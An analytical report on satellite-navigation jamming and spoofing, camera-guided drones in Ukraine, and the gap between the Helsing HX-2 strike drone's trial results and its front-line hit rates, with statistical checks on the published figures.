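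Militarnyi's *Russian Electronic Warfare Units in Kaliningrad Are Redirecting Ukrainian Drones* relays a press investigation that traces the false coordinates to Kaliningrad, a Russian territory between Poland and Lithuania. Transmitters there cannot easily explain the Finnish cases, because south-eastern Finland is more than 700 km away. The Earth's curvature limits the range of a transmitter on a 50-metre mast to about 160 km for a drone flying at 1,000 metres. A closer source is more likely. Windward has observed persistent jamming at all of Russia's oil export ports, some of which are on the Gulf of Finland.

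It is unclear whether Russia sends drones into NATO countries on purpose, according to an article republished by UNDEF's *Varios drones ucranianos impactaron en tres estados bálticos*, and Western officials have called the incidents accidents. Defending the ports is enough to explain them. To hit a chosen chimney, a spoofing operator would have to know the drone's planned route, follow its true position and keep adjusting the forged one. The Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a German political foundation, also notes that few of the hundreds of drones launched towards north-western Russia have strayed, which fits an unintended side effect better than a deliberate campaign.

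### The air ambulance crash in New Mexico

Shortly after midnight on 14 May 2026, a Beech C90 air ambulance hit a mountain near Ruidoso, New Mexico, while the American military was jamming GPS in the area. Two pilots and two flight nurses died. The flight was on its way to collect a patient. NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report* (2026) gives the sequence:

| Local time | Event |
|---|---|
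| 11:52 p.m. | The aircraft leaves Roswell |
| 12:00 a.m. | A controller tells the crew they are 1,000 feet too high; the pilot reports losing GPS and asks for a heading |
| 12:05 | The controller's supervisor contacts the military to stop the jamming |
| 12:07 | The aircraft's position broadcasts return to their normal rate |
| 12:08 | The crew reports seeing Ruidoso and receives clearance for a visual approach |
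| 12:10 | The supervisor tells the military it can resume jamming; the broadcasts become sparse again and the aircraft begins to descend |
| 12:15 | The aircraft hits the mountain at about 9,950 feet (3,030 metres) |

The air was clear but there was no moon, and the Capitan Mountains lay between the aircraft and the airport. The crew may have seen the lights of the town beyond an unlit ridge, although the NTSB does not suggest this.

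The NTSB has not named a cause. Its preliminary report records the jamming and the pilot's report of losing GPS but draws no conclusion about how they relate to the crash. Some other accounts go further. *GPS Interference Testing* (Interior Department, 2026), an American safety bulletin, says the NTSB believes jamming "may have contributed" to the crew's loss of navigation. The NTSB's final report should appear in 2027, according to *Military jamming disrupted a medical plane's GPS system before it crashed* (Funk, 2026).

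Jamming alone may not explain it. The crew's briefing contained a warning of the jamming, although AOPA, an American pilots' association, says it is unclear whether they noticed it. Experts told Funk that the pilots should have been able to land using ground-based navigation or by sight. But the airport's automatic weather broadcast was out of service. Without a local pressure reading to set the altimeter, the rules did not authorise either of the airport's instrument approaches, including the one that used a ground-based radio beam.

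The preliminary report does not mention a terrain-warning system. If the aircraft had one, jamming could have disabled its look-ahead function during the last five minutes. One of the more important questions for the final report is whether this happened.

Humphreys, who has taken part in tests at the nearby White Sands missile range, thinks the aircraft probably met "cover jamming", according to the UT Radionavigation Laboratory's *NTSB Investigates GPS Jamming in New Mexico Plane Crash* (2026). Some tests there involve spoofing, and the Army surrounds them with powerful jammers so that the forged signals do not mislead civilian aircraft. The reasoning is sound, since a crew can respond to a missing position more easily than to a false one, but jamming protects aircraft only if their crews can manage without GPS. Three other aircraft reported losing GPS that night, and one crew had trouble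 identifying a ground beacon.

### Checking a position before using it

An inertial navigation system can expose a sudden jump to a false position. An airliner's inertial position typically drifts by a kilometre or two an hour, so if GPS suddenly shows a position 100 km away, the GPS must be wrong. A gradual change is much harder to detect. A forged position that moves away from the true one at half a metre per second is off by 1.8 km after an hour, which is within the normal drift. A tighter limit on the difference allowed between the GPS and inertial positions would detect the forgery sooner but also raise more false alarms.

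Comparing the GPS position with the inertial one reveals a false signal only if the inertial system is independent of GPS. Many inertial systems built since about 2010 use GPS to correct their drift, so a false position can corrupt their output, although OPSGROUP notes that they also calculate a purely inertial position. Ground beacons would also reveal the error, but some flight computers compare the beacons' stored locations with the false GPS position and reject the beacons as too distant.

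A receiver whose antenna has several elements can also check which direction signals come from. Real satellites are spread across the sky, while a single spoofer transmits from one direction. A large ship could use two ordinary receivers, one at the bow and one at the stern. If they are 200 metres apart but report the same position, the signals are probably forged.

Authentication adds a digital signature that lets the receiver check who created a message. Europe's Galileo satellites now offer this on a civilian signal. The signature covers the satellite's message but not the signal's arrival time, which the receiver uses to calculate distance. An attacker can therefore record genuine signals and rebroadcast them, and a receiver that accepts them will calculate the position where the attacker recorded them. Like military encryption, authentication does not protect against jamming.

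Receivers that use several satellite systems and frequencies force an attacker to forge or jam more signals, and can compare the results from each. IATA cautions that these receivers cost more and that broadband interference can cover all the frequencies at once. Many ships and, according to Humphreys, all aircraft now flying have built-in receivers that use only the original civilian GPS signal. A phone may do better than these built-in receivers, but Humphreys warns that an insurer might refuse to pay for a collision if the crew relied on unapproved equipment.

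Crews can return to older methods, such as ground beacons, radar and headings from a controller, but these depend on people and equipment that may be in short supply. Over seven months, interference left 382 aircraft needing headings from the control centre that recorded the false terrain warnings. In a sample of about 370,000 flights, IATA found that receivers often took more than 30 minutes to recover.

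Crews may also not know when they can use GPS again, because a receiver can appear normal while it still holds false data. Pilots can stop the flight computer from using GPS, but many wrongly believe that this also protects the terrain-warning computer. A switch that cut the receiver off from every other system would turn spoofing into a simple loss of GPS, which crews can recognise and train for.

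Other radio signals could also serve as a backup. Zak Kassas, an engineer at Ohio State University, and his laboratory drove a ground vehicle nearly 5 km through the Mojave Desert during deliberate GPS jamming and used signals from mobile-phone towers to locate it. Scientific American reports an error of a couple of metres. The method works only within range of towers, so a ship far from land would have to use other signals, such as those from Starlink's communication satellites.

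## Drones that steer by camera when the radio link is jammed

Most of the small attack drones in Ukraine carry no satellite-navigation receiver, so forged positions cannot misdirect them. A pilot steers by radio while watching the drone's camera feed through goggles, so soldiers call them first-person-view (FPV) drones. Jamming can break the radio link, and both armies have responded with software that lets a drone finish its attack without the pilot. Stepanenko (2025), in *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*, dates the first Russian drones of this kind to 2023 and the first Ukrainian demonstration to March 2024.

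### Three signals that jamming can cut

A drone may depend on three radio signals. The control link carries the pilot's commands to the drone, the video link carries the camera picture back to the pilot, and satellite navigation gives the drone its position.

Cheap FPV drones fly without satellite navigation. *I Fought in Ukraine and Here's Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck* (Jajcay, 2025) draws on six months that Jajcay, a former Slovak officer, spent with a Ukrainian FPV team in 2024 and 2025. The team's drones had no GPS, compass or inertial navigation, so pilots relied on their knowledge of the terrain and a navigator's spoken directions. Long-range drones, by contrast, mainly need to determine their position, as they may fly hundreds of kilometres along a planned route without a pilot.

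A jammer close to the target usually cuts the control link before the video link, because the control receiver is on the drone. If the pilot is 10 km from the drone, the jammer is 200 metres from it, and both transmit at the same power, the jamming reaches the drone 2,500 times as strong as the pilot's commands. The video receiver is next to the pilot, about equally far from the drone and the jammer, so the jammer needs more power to drown out the picture.

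Portable Russian jammers protect a radius of roughly 200 to 300 metres, according to CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*. Larger jammers cover much wider areas. The Washington think tank based the study on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian military officials and with Ukrainian and American manufacturers.

Hills and buildings can also break the radio link as a drone descends towards its target. Jajcay describes pilots who flew the drone higher, pointed it at the target and hoped that momentum would carry it there. Software that can complete the attack without the link therefore helps even when nobody is jamming.

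### How software replaces each signal

The pilot flies the drone until the target is in view, marks it on the screen and hands over control to the software. The software then finds the marked object in each new frame and steers the drone towards it without the control link. Pilots call this form of terminal guidance "pixel lock". The New York Times' *The Dawn of the A.I. Drone* (2025) describes an attack on a warehouse near the village of Borysivka, where Russian jammers had stopped two ordinary drones. A third drone, with terminal guidance, lost its link on the way down but still hit the building. It was unclear whether the strike harmed anyone inside.

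Replacing the video link is harder because, when the pilot has no usable picture, the software has to find a target and classify it, for example as a tank or a lorry. CSIS reports that recognition ranges have grown from 300 metres to an average of about 1 km in combat, and up to 2 km in optimal conditions. But a Ukrainian developer told Stepanenko's sources in May 2025 that FPV cameras could not recognise targets at 500 metres.

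Differences between cameras could explain the disagreement. Suppose each pixel of a wide-angle camera covers 1 metre of the scene at 500 metres. A vehicle 6 metres long then spans 30 pixels at 100 metres, six at 500 metres and three at 1 km. Six pixels are probably too few to tell a tank from a lorry. A lens with a fifth of the field of view would give 30 pixels at 500 metres, but it would show much less of the surroundings.

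Software can follow a marked object with less detail than it needs to classify one. NORDA Dynamics, a Ukrainian company that sells a guidance module for other makers' drones, extended the range of its pixel lock from 400 to 2,000 metres by summer 2025, according to The New York Times.

Long-range drones navigate by pictures of the ground instead of satellite signals. The software can use the ground's movement across successive frames to estimate how far the drone has travelled, but small errors add up, as they do in inertial navigation. An error of 1% of the distance would put a drone 600 metres off course after it crossed the 60-km-wide belt of jammers that CSIS describes along the Russian border. The software therefore also compares roads, rivers and other features with stored satellite images. Each correct match updates the drone's estimated position and removes the accumulated error.

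Matching works only where the ground has enough distinctive features. Reconnaissance drones made by the American company Skydio at first had to fly below 30 metres to navigate by camera, because their cameras could not pick out enough detail from higher up. CSIS reports that the company later raised the limit to 300 metres.

### What the published hit rates count

Some widely used figures for piloted drones come from a Ukrainian official, who gave them in July 2024. Reuters' *Ukraine’s AI drones are now actively deployed in combat* reported them later that year. The table compares these figures with the estimates from CSIS and Jajcay.

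| Source | Drones | Hit rate | Who counted | What counted as a hit | Failed launches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters | Piloted, most units | 30–50% | An official, method not given | Not defined | Not stated |
| Reuters | Piloted, new pilots | As low as 10% | An official, method not given | Not defined | Not stated |
| CSIS | Piloted | 10–20% | Estimate from interviews | Not defined | Not stated |
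| CSIS | With autonomous navigation | 70–80% | Estimate from interviews | Striking within a "reasonable radius" | Not stated |
| Jajcay | Piloted, one team | 43% | A team member | Reaching the right target and exploding | Left out |
| Jajcay | The same team, with declined missions included | 20–30% | A team member | Reaching the right target and exploding | Counted if they led the team to decline a mission |

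The official also predicted that drones with AI guidance could reach about 80%. CSIS presents its 70–80% figure as an actual result because several people from different military organisations and companies agreed on it, but it does not report a count of flights.

CSIS says the software makes a strike three to four times as likely to succeed. Some of its interviewees sell guidance systems, so the estimate partly reflects sellers' claims. It also doesn't quite fit the study's own figures, since a hit rate that rises from 10–20% to 70–80% is 3.5 to 8 times as high. For highly skilled pilots, whose hit rate CSIS puts at 30–50%, reaching 70–80% would make it only 1.4 to 2.7 times as high. CSIS also reports that a target now takes one or two drones instead of eight or nine, but this adds little evidence because it roughly follows from the same hit rates.

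A loose definition of a hit also makes the software look better. CSIS explains that a guided drone will probably hit a tank somewhere, but not necessarily where the armour is thin, so it may disable the tank without destroying it. As with Excalibur, a hit rate is of little use without the distance or damage that counted as a hit.

Jajcay's breakdown can be used to check whether 70–80% is plausible. Enemy jamming brought down the drone in 31% of the team's sorties, unannounced Ukrainian jamming in about 3%, and interference from other drones in at least 3%. In about another 10%, the drone hit the target but did not explode. If these categories don't overlap, missed targets, collisions with trees and flat batteries account for the other failures, about 10% of sorties.

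If software had saved every sortie lost to jamming or interference, which was 37% of all sorties, the hit rate would have risen by only 30 percentage points, to 73%, because about one in five drones that reached their targets failed to explode. The CSIS figure is therefore close to the best that this team could have achieved with perfect guidance. If the software had saved half of the lost sorties, the hit rate would have been 58%. A quarter of the drones also had faults that kept them from taking off, so even with a hit rate of 73% per sortie, only about 55% of the drones supplied would have hit their targets.

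Jammer placement is one reason perfect guidance is unlikely. According to Stepanenko, the head of a Ukrainian drone maker said in 2024 that Russia placed jammers along the front line instead of near the targets, which made it hard to stay connected after launch. A pilot who loses the video that early cannot mark a target. Some drones can hold their height, speed and direction until they are through the jammed area, but the pilot still has to regain the link and find the target.

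A module can be worth buying even if the hit rate with it is far below 70–80%. Jajcay puts the cost of one sortie at about $500, and CSIS reports that one company's module costs $50 to $100. At $100, the module lowers the cost per hit if it raises the hit rate by more than a fifth, for instance from 43% to 52%.

### Software compared with a skilled pilot

The best independent evidence comes from people who fly the drones, and much of it is unfavourable. *Emergent Approaches to Combined Arms Manoeuvre in Ukraine* (Watling, 2025) draws on visits to Ukrainian brigades and drone regiments. One experienced officer said pilots who still had a video feed would never use pixel lock, because against most targets it caused "a massive reduction in effectiveness". The exceptions were air-defence systems, other drones and jammers' antennas, which have regular outlines. Technicians in a Ukrainian brigade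 told The New York Times that weapons with AI guidance tended to be brittle and less accurate than those under skilled human control.

Other pilots depend on the software. *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (Pavlov and Hunder, 2025) quotes a pilot with the call sign Mex, who said of a 20-km strike against what appeared to be a Russian tank, "Without the additional guidance, we simply could not hit it."

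These accounts are compatible, because the officer was comparing the software with a pilot who could see, while Mex was comparing it with one who had lost the picture. If, for example, a pilot with a working link hits 60% of targets and the software hits 40%, handing over control before the link fails lowers the hit rate unless the link fails in more than a third of attacks. Jajcay's team lost 37% of its sorties to jamming and interference. At that rate, the pilot alone would have hit 38% of targets and the software 40%. Using the software only after the link failed would have raised the hit rate to 53%, provided the pilot had always marked the target in time.

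Demonstrations tend to leave out the conditions in which the software works poorly. The New York Times watched NORDA's drone chase a lone, slow car through farmland in western Ukraine for half an hour, in daylight and with no trees or power lines in the way. Once locked on, the drone closed in every time. Stepanenko's developer said that quadcopters at the front had trouble following moving targets and that the technology was still "raw".

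Strikes are also hard to confirm, because the pilot cannot see the last seconds of the flight when jamming cuts the video link. By November 2024, NORDA had delivered more than 10,000 copies of its software. An executive told Reuters that drones using it had definitely destroyed three tanks and hit many logistics targets, but that the company could not always confirm strikes. The small number of confirmed tanks is therefore weak evidence that the software fails. Published videos overstate success, since armies have little reason to publish misses. European Security & Defence's *Beyond the Drone Line* (2025) notes that FPV drones have received outsized attention largely because they are well suited to filming strikes.

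### The spread in 2025 and 2026

In 2024 Ukraine began buying 10,000 drones with AI features, according to CSIS, or about 0.5% of the nearly 2 million drones it built that year. Stepanenko found in June 2025 that neither side was yet using such drones at scale. NORDA alone had supplied more than 50,000 modules by the end of 2025, according to The New York Times. Those modules would have equipped less than 2% of the FPV drones Ukraine built in 2025, a total that the Institute for the Study of War puts at close to 3 million and the Australian Army Research Centre at 4.5 million. Dozens of other systems were in use by then, so the overall share was higher, but The New York Times reported that drones under full human control remained far more common.

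In 2026 the software spread to fixed-wing drones that attack supply routes well behind the front. Axe (2026) writes in *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* that these drones began striking Russian convoys relentlessly that spring, and argues that AI guidance has largely solved the jamming problem that Jajcay described. Ukraine's defence ministry also reports a sharp increase in strikes on roads, depots and command posts, according to Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine uses AI to guide long-range drone strikes through electronic warfare*.

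Neither account gives a hit rate. Strikes can increase because the drones have improved, because there are more of them, or because Ukraine is finding more targets. An analyst in RUSI's *How AI drones are changing the war in Ukraine* attributes part of Ukraine's improvement on the battlefield to better use of drones, but more of it to better coordination between drones, infantry and artillery.

Watling reports that Ukrainian units in 2025 thought earlier drones that navigated by terrain had a low success rate and were easy to intercept, though useful for making Russia use up its air-defence missiles. Better navigation does not stop drones from being intercepted. According to Militarnyi, RUSI estimated that about 10% of long-range drones reached their targets even when Russian air defences were saturated or broken through.

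Russia has been developing similar systems. Kryzhanivska (2026) reports in *Ukraine Drone Brief* that Russia struck Kyiv on 2 December 2026 with drones that use autonomous guidance. One Ukrainian analyst she cites thinks Russia's recent daytime attacks serve partly to calibrate camera guidance. That is plausible, because drones are easier to shoot down by day but their cameras work better. The analyst also mentions frightening the population as a possible motive.

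### What a camera cannot see through

Radio jamming does not stop a camera from working, but the camera needs light and a clear view. Fog reduces the contrast of objects more the farther away they are, as it does for a car's camera. Smoke has a similar effect, and defenders can produce it when they need it. Few FPV drones have night vision, which doubles their price, and Jajcay points out that a Ukrainian winter night lasts 14 hours.

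Thermal cameras detect differences in temperature, so they work in the dark but perform poorly around the times of day when vehicles and the ground are about equally warm. Watling reports that Ukrainian planners usually start assaults at one of these times, and in bad weather if possible, because enemy drones then perform poorly. Artillery aimed in advance at known positions remains effective in both conditions.

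Camouflage and decoys are meant to defeat the software's object recognition. CSIS describes inflatable tanks and false artillery positions as one of the most pressing challenges for recognition software, but elsewhere says that AI counters them by picking up differences that people miss. Ukraine's defence ministry says its systems compare shape, surface texture and heat. Neither source publishes an error rate. Russian troops have painted vehicles with zebra-like stripes, apparently to make them look unlike the software's training images. This suggests that the troops take the software seriously, but it isn't evidence that the stripes prevent recognition.

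The software can lose the target even when the camera has a clear view. The target grows from a few pixels to most of the picture as the drone approaches, so the software has to keep updating its record of what the target looks like. If a nearby object gets into that record, the drone may start to follow the wrong thing. Footage from January 2024 showed a Russian Lancet-3 drone lock onto an armoured vehicle, then turn aside at the last minute and hit a pile of debris, though Stepanenko does not give the cause.

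Locking on from farther away gives the software more time to lose the target. Suppose the software has a 2% chance of losing the target in each second, and the drone flies at 25 metres per second. From 300 metres, just outside a portable jammer's range, the attack takes 12 seconds and the chance of keeping the lock is 78%. From 1 km, it takes 40 seconds and the chance falls to 45%. A pilot would therefore do best to wait until the drone is just outside the jammer's range before locking on, but pilots often don't know where the jammer is.

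### Who chooses the target

CSIS found that people still made the decision to attack, and that no system in Ukraine normally found, selected and attacked targets entirely by itself. Ukraine's government says a person must make any decision to strike.

With pixel lock, a person makes that decision early and may be unable to reverse it. If the pilot locks on from 2 km away and the link then fails, a drone flying at 25 metres per second takes another 80 seconds to reach the target. Nobody can call it off if an ambulance pulls up beside the target during that time. The software can also influence the choice of target. Mex said that his system had been trained on vehicles such as cars and motorcycles, and that if he placed the marker slightly off a distant car, the system would move the marker onto the car. This corrects small aiming errors, but on a busy road it could also select the wrong vehicle.

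Newer long-range drones rely more on software. According to the Ukrainian ministry, an operator flies the drone to a chosen area, where onboard software takes over, recognises military equipment and attacks it. The operator chooses the area and the type of target, but not necessarily the individual vehicle. In May 2025, Russia was reportedly testing drones that needed no operator approval for the final strike. The CSIS finding may therefore already be out of date for some systems.

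Recognition errors matter more when nobody checks them. Suppose the software recognises 90% of military vehicles and wrongly labels 5% of civilian ones as military. If one vehicle in 20 on a road behind the front is military, about half of the vehicles it selects will be civilian. Restricting attacks to roads that only the army uses would greatly reduce the problem, but requires good intelligence.

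### A cable instead of a radio

Fibre-optic drones avoid jamming more simply, by unwinding a thin glass cable as they fly that carries the pilot's commands and the video as light. Russia began using these drones en masse in its campaign to retake the Kursk region, then spread them along the whole front from 2025, according to the Washington Examiner's *How drone warfare developed in Ukraine in 2025*. Stepanenko writes that the Russian and Ukrainian armies both turned to fibre while their camera guidance was still immature.

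With a fibre-optic cable, the pilot keeps a clear picture until impact and can still turn away from a decoy or a civilian. The drone can also land beside a road and wait hours for a vehicle. But the cable can snag, and the drone cannot easily circle or double back. Jajcay met several pilots who refused to use fibre for these reasons. A drone with 10 km of cable cost about twice as much as a radio-controlled one of similar range, so it would have to hit 86% of the time to match the cost per hit of a radio drone that hits 43% of the time. The extra cost is much easier to justify under heavy jamming, when radio drones hardly work.

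A fibre-optic cable does not help a drone's camera see in fog or darkness, and the enemy can still find and attack the pilot. A cable is also impractical for drones that attack supply routes up to 200 km behind the front, so these drones depend on stored maps and onboard recognition when jamming cuts off their other signals.

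## One strike drone in trials and at the front: the HX-2

Most published hit rates for drones in Ukraine are hard to compare because they cover different models, crews and definitions of a hit. Results for the HX-2, a German strike drone, are easier to compare because several armies have used the same basic design. It reportedly hit its target in all 17 launches in a German trial in October 2025, but in only five of 14 missions at the front in Ukraine.

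Helsing, a Munich company founded in 2021, makes the HX-2. The drone weighs 12 kg, takes off from a catapult and flies up to 100 km at up to 220 km/h. Once the operator has confirmed a target, the software is meant to steer the drone to it by camera even if the radio link fails. Helsing (2024) introduced the drone as resistant to jamming. Janes quotes company information with the stronger claim that it is "immune to electronic warfare".

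### Where the figures come from

Kohanets and Frolova report in *Bundeswehr Moves on $1.04 Billion AI Drone Order After 90% Hit Rate* that the German trial took place in secret at the Munster training area and that the result leaked to the press. A rival drone, Stark's Virtus, missed twice in the same trial, so not every drone would pass the test. Carsten Breuer, the head of Germany's armed forces, later said that both drones had hit their targets more than 90% of the time in recent tests.

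Ukraine supplied the front-line figure in a document it sent to the German defence ministry, according to Militarnyi's *WELT*, a summary of a report in the newspaper Die Welt. ECCI's *Germany Invests in Killer Drones, but Strikes Miss the Mark in Ukraine* (2026) reprints a POLITICO article that gives the same figure, citing internal ministry information. The two reports probably rely on the same document, so their agreement is little extra evidence that the figure is correct.

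In spring 2026 American soldiers used the HX-2 at Project Flytrap, an exercise in Lithuania. Litnarovych (2026), in *Ukraine-Proven Helsing HX-2 Drone Gets US Army Trial Run in Lithuania*, relays the result from the news site Axios, and Militarnyi's *U.S. Army Tests German HX-2 Drones Already Used by Ukraine* attributes the count to the US military. The most favourable combat figure comes from soldiers of Ukraine's 59th Brigade in a video by the state-owned outlet UNITED24, described in Draft IDF's *HX-2 Drone by Helsing Proves Successful in Ukraine*. Helsing itself gave Rozouvan (2026) the result of a later test in Portugal, reported in *Growing Ukrainian demand for Helsing's HX-2 LT amid Starlink concerns*.

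| Date and place | Conditions | Result | Who counted | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025, Munster, Germany | Military trial | 17 hits in 17 launches | Not named; leaked result | Kohanets and Frolova |
| Before February 2026, Ukrainian front | Combat | 5 hits in 14 missions | Ukrainian document | Militarnyi, ECCI |
| April–May 2026, Lithuania | Exercise with jamming | 15 hits and two near-misses in 17 engagements | US military | Litnarovych, Militarnyi |
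| Later in 2026, Ukrainian front | Combat | About 80% of launched drones | The soldiers who used them | Draft IDF |
| September–October 2026, Portugal | Exercise with satellite navigation jammed | "100% strike rate", no number of flights | Helsing | Rozouvan |

British soldiers also used the drone in Kenya in 2025, but published counts of those uses conflict. Molinelli (2025), in *The British Army tests the Helsing HX-2 in Kenya*, gives 15. Calibre Defence's *Haraka Storm* mentions success in "all 17 of its tests" while discussing Kenya, but that number may come from the German trial.

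### What 14 or 17 flights can show

A drone that hits 80% of the time would still score 17 out of 17 in about one trial in 44, because 0.8<sup>17</sup> is about 2.3%, so a perfect score in a short trial does not prove that a drone never misses. A 95% interval gives the range of true hit rates that fit a result reasonably well. At the lower end of the range, a score this high or higher would occur 2.5% of the time, and at the upper end, a score this low or lower would occur 2.5% of the time.

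| Result | Observed hit rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 17 of 17 (Germany) | 100% | 80.5–100% |
| 5 of 14 (Ukrainian front) | 36% | 12.8–64.9% |
| 15 of 17 (Lithuania) | 88% | 63.6–98.5% |

The German and Ukrainian intervals do not overlap. Together, the two sets contain 31 flights and nine failures, all of them at the front. If the drone had been equally likely to fail in both places, the chance of all nine failures falling among the 14 front-line missions would have been the number of ways to choose nine of those 14, divided by the number of ways to choose nine of all 31:

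2,002 / 20,160,075 ≈ 1 in 10,000

This calculation treats each flight as a separate test, which overstates the evidence against chance if one faulty batch or one badly placed antenna spoiled several missions. But even if the 14 missions contained only as much information as seven independent ones, with three hits, chance would produce a gap this large about one time in 300, so it is still a poor explanation.

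The German and Lithuanian results are consistent with the same hit rate. If two misses fall at random among 34 shots, both land in the same trial almost half the time. The Lithuanian result is clearly better than the early front-line one. If the true rates were equal, there would be less than a 1% chance of a difference this large.

The soldiers did not say how many launches their 80% hit rate was based on, so no confidence interval can be calculated for it. Eight hits in ten launches would give a 95% confidence interval of 44% to 97%, while 80 hits in 100 would give one of 71% to 87%.

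### What went wrong at the front

Some of the failures occurred at launch and had nothing to do with sensing. In January 2026 Bloomberg reported on a presentation that a unit of the German defence ministry had prepared the previous November. Espreso's *Ukraine suspends orders for Helsing's AI drones following battlefield test setbacks* (2026) relays the presentation's finding that only 25% of HX-2s launched successfully in front-line tests by Ukraine's 14th Regiment. Three people told Bloomberg that mechanical problems with the catapult had affected the launches.

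Unstable video is mainly a communication problem, and sources disagree about how often Russian forces were responsible. POLITICO reported that technical problems, not Russian countermeasures, caused most of the failures in the 14 missions, while Defence24's *Germany bets big on kamikaze drones with a spotty record in Ukraine* blames Russian jamming. Bloomberg's sources also said that jamming near the front had cut the connection between drones and their operators. A pilot whose picture breaks up cannot easily tell a weak transmitter from a jammer, so some failures may have been misclassified as technical faults or enemy action.

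The missing software affected sensing. The presentation listed three functions the drones were supposed to have: guidance on the way to the target, guidance in the final approach, and finding the target by camera. Espreso writes that the drones did not have all three installed, while Kyiv Post writes that they lacked all the AI components needed. On either account, some drones flew with a camera but without the software to make full use of it. The missing software would also have made jamming and unstable video much more damaging. It may well have been the largest single cause of the failures, but the published figures do not break them down by cause.

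According to Defence24, the HX-2's camera was fixed and had no zoom, so crews had to fly dangerously close to identify a target, and lost more drones before they could strike. If the pilot can recognise a lorry only from 500 metres, then at 220 km/h he or she has about 8 seconds to identify it, confirm it and attack. A zoom lens that allowed recognition from 2 km would give the pilot about 33 seconds.

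Cloud also disrupted an HX-2 flight near Pokrovsk, in eastern Ukraine, in March 2026, when a reporter joined the crew for DW's *AI drones made in Germany see duty on Ukraine's front line* (2026). The crew had chosen the day for its good weather, but the sky clouded over, the pilot had difficulty navigating and the crew aborted the flight. Cloud below a drone hides the ground from its camera, which could explain the difficulty. The commander, who uses the call sign Black, said the drone could find targets by itself but could not tell whether a target had already been destroyed. He also said that, like most drones, it was vulnerable to electronic warfare.

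### Why a trial is easier than a mission

A front-line mission succeeds only if the drone takes off, keeps its link, finds its way, reaches a target that the pilot can identify, and hits it. If each of these five steps succeeds 80% of the time, the mission succeeds 33% of the time, close to the Ukrainian result. A trial may test only the last step or two. The German army's live-fire trials of November 2026 focused on the approach to the target and the effect of the warhead (Höller, 2026, *German attack drones pass live-fire tests, with first deliveries planned this year*). The HX-2 passed, but the procurement office did not disclose the number of shots or the success rate.

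Targets are usually easier in trials too. Footage from another German test range shows a truck-sized target. At the front, a reconnaissance crew first has to find the target, often dozens of kilometres away. By the time the drone arrives, the target may have moved or be under camouflage.

Nobody normally shoots at the drone in a trial, either. Ukraine's general staff says its forces stopped 7,225 of the 7,947 Lancet and Molniya strike drones that Russia launched in one week of autumn 2026, or 91%, according to hartpunkt's *Abschussquote von Loitering Munition* (2026) ("interception rate of loitering munitions"). If Russia stopped even half of the HX-2s, only half would hit, even with perfect guidance. The 59th Brigade's soldiers blamed their failures on faulty launches and lost signals and did not mention interception. Russia may rarely shoot down the HX-2, which Black considers a harder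 target than the crew's previous drone, or the soldiers' rough account may have left out such losses.

Operator skill is a weaker explanation. In Kenya, Helsing's staff carried out only the first launch and British soldiers did the rest. Defence Blog's *British Army trials new recon-strike drones in Kenya* describes 18 days of testing without direct support from the developer, though the account came from a Helsing employee who worked alongside the soldiers. The US Army's chief technology officer told Axios that the company's engineers were present "in force" in Lithuania. But Helsing's staff also took part in tests at the Ukrainian front, so their presence alone cannot explain the better results elsewhere.

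What counts as an attempt can change the success rate as much as any of these causes. The drone that DW's reporter watched failed to start, took off at the second try and then had to abandon its flight. On the next deployment, the crew hit a truck. The success rate is 100% if we count completed attacks (one), 50% if we count flights (two) and at most 33% if we count launch attempts (at least three).

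The two unfavorable figures from the front, a 25% launch rate and five hits in 14 missions, must also count different things. If only a quarter of the 14 drones had taken off, no more than three or four could have hit anything. If the 14 missions include only drones that got into the air, and the 25% launch rate applied to the same period, about 9% of the drones taken to the catapult hit their targets. The true share is probably higher, since a crew can often try again with a drone that fails to launch.

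### Helsing's reply

Helsing rejected much of the criticism in a statement of 19 January 2026 (Helsing, 2026). It said the HX-2 had passed its front-line tests, Ukraine had approved it for use at the front, and it was in the army's central ordering system. According to the company, more than six units wanted to order the drone, and the unit that had tested it had asked for over 1,000 more. Helsing also said it was delivering several hundred a month and that the drone had scored at or very close to 100% in military tests in Germany, Britain and Kenya.

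The testing unit's request is probably the strongest part of this reply. Soldiers who had watched the drone fail would be unlikely to ask for 1,000 more unless they thought it useful or expected Helsing to fix it. The request is weaker evidence than a purchase would be, because Germany pays for the drones. Requests from individual units are also consistent with Bloomberg's report that Ukraine was holding back new orders, since a unit can want a weapon its ministry has not decided to buy.

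Helsing also had good grounds to question the presentation. The Defense Post's *Helsing Disputes Reports Ukraine Paused HX-2 Drone Orders* quotes a spokesperson who called it "unapproved and unverified", and the German ministry confirmed that the ministry's management had not reviewed or approved it. The presentation may have included errors that a review would have caught, though the lack of review does not make it wrong. The objection does not apply to the 5-of-14 figure, which came from a separate document.

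Helsing told POLITICO that Ukraine had used only a "low double-digit" number of HX-2s at the front, too few to draw reliable conclusions from that figure. Fourteen missions are indeed too few to establish whether the hit rate was 20% or 60%, but they are enough to show that it was well below the rate in Germany, which rests on only three more flights. Helsing added that lower hit rates are normal in combat. That is true of most weapons used in Ukraine, but the HX-2's advertised resistance to jamming was supposed to reduce the difference.

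### From a few missions to thousands

Fiorenza reports in *Ukraine conflict* that in July 2025 Helsing expected the HX-2 to complete its qualification for Ukraine within weeks. The later reports of launch failures and missing software suggest that the drone reached the front before it was fully ready. Defence officials and company representatives told the press that the poor results came from an earlier configuration and that rapid upgrades would improve them.

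Helsing's simpler HF-1 also performed poorly at first, a senior sergeant near Pokrovsk told DW. Helsing responded to the soldiers' complaints, and the drone later hit more than half of its targets in that area. Helsing representatives were also due to visit the HX-2 crew to examine faults that the soldiers did not want to make public.

By March 2026 Russian forces were complaining about HX-2 strikes, according to Militarnyi's *Russians Begin Complaining About German HX-2 Drone Strikes*. In October a defence industry source told Rozouvan that Ukrainian forces had flown thousands of HX-2 missions in the past year. If Helsing's "low double-digit" figure was right, nearly all of these took place after January 2026. The source said some units praised the drone for reaching targets near the city of Donetsk, where Russia jams the Starlink satellite connection that other drones use. The HX-2 uses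 its own radio link instead.

The soldiers' 80% is consistent with this improvement. A drone with a true hit rate of 80% would hit five or fewer times in 14 missions in only about one of every 2,600 such trials, so if both figures are accurate, either the drone and the way it was used improved or the soldiers counted differently. Catapult faults and lost signals still caused failures, so Helsing had apparently made those problems less common without eliminating them. It is unclear whether the company replaced the fixed camera or installed all the missing software on every drone.

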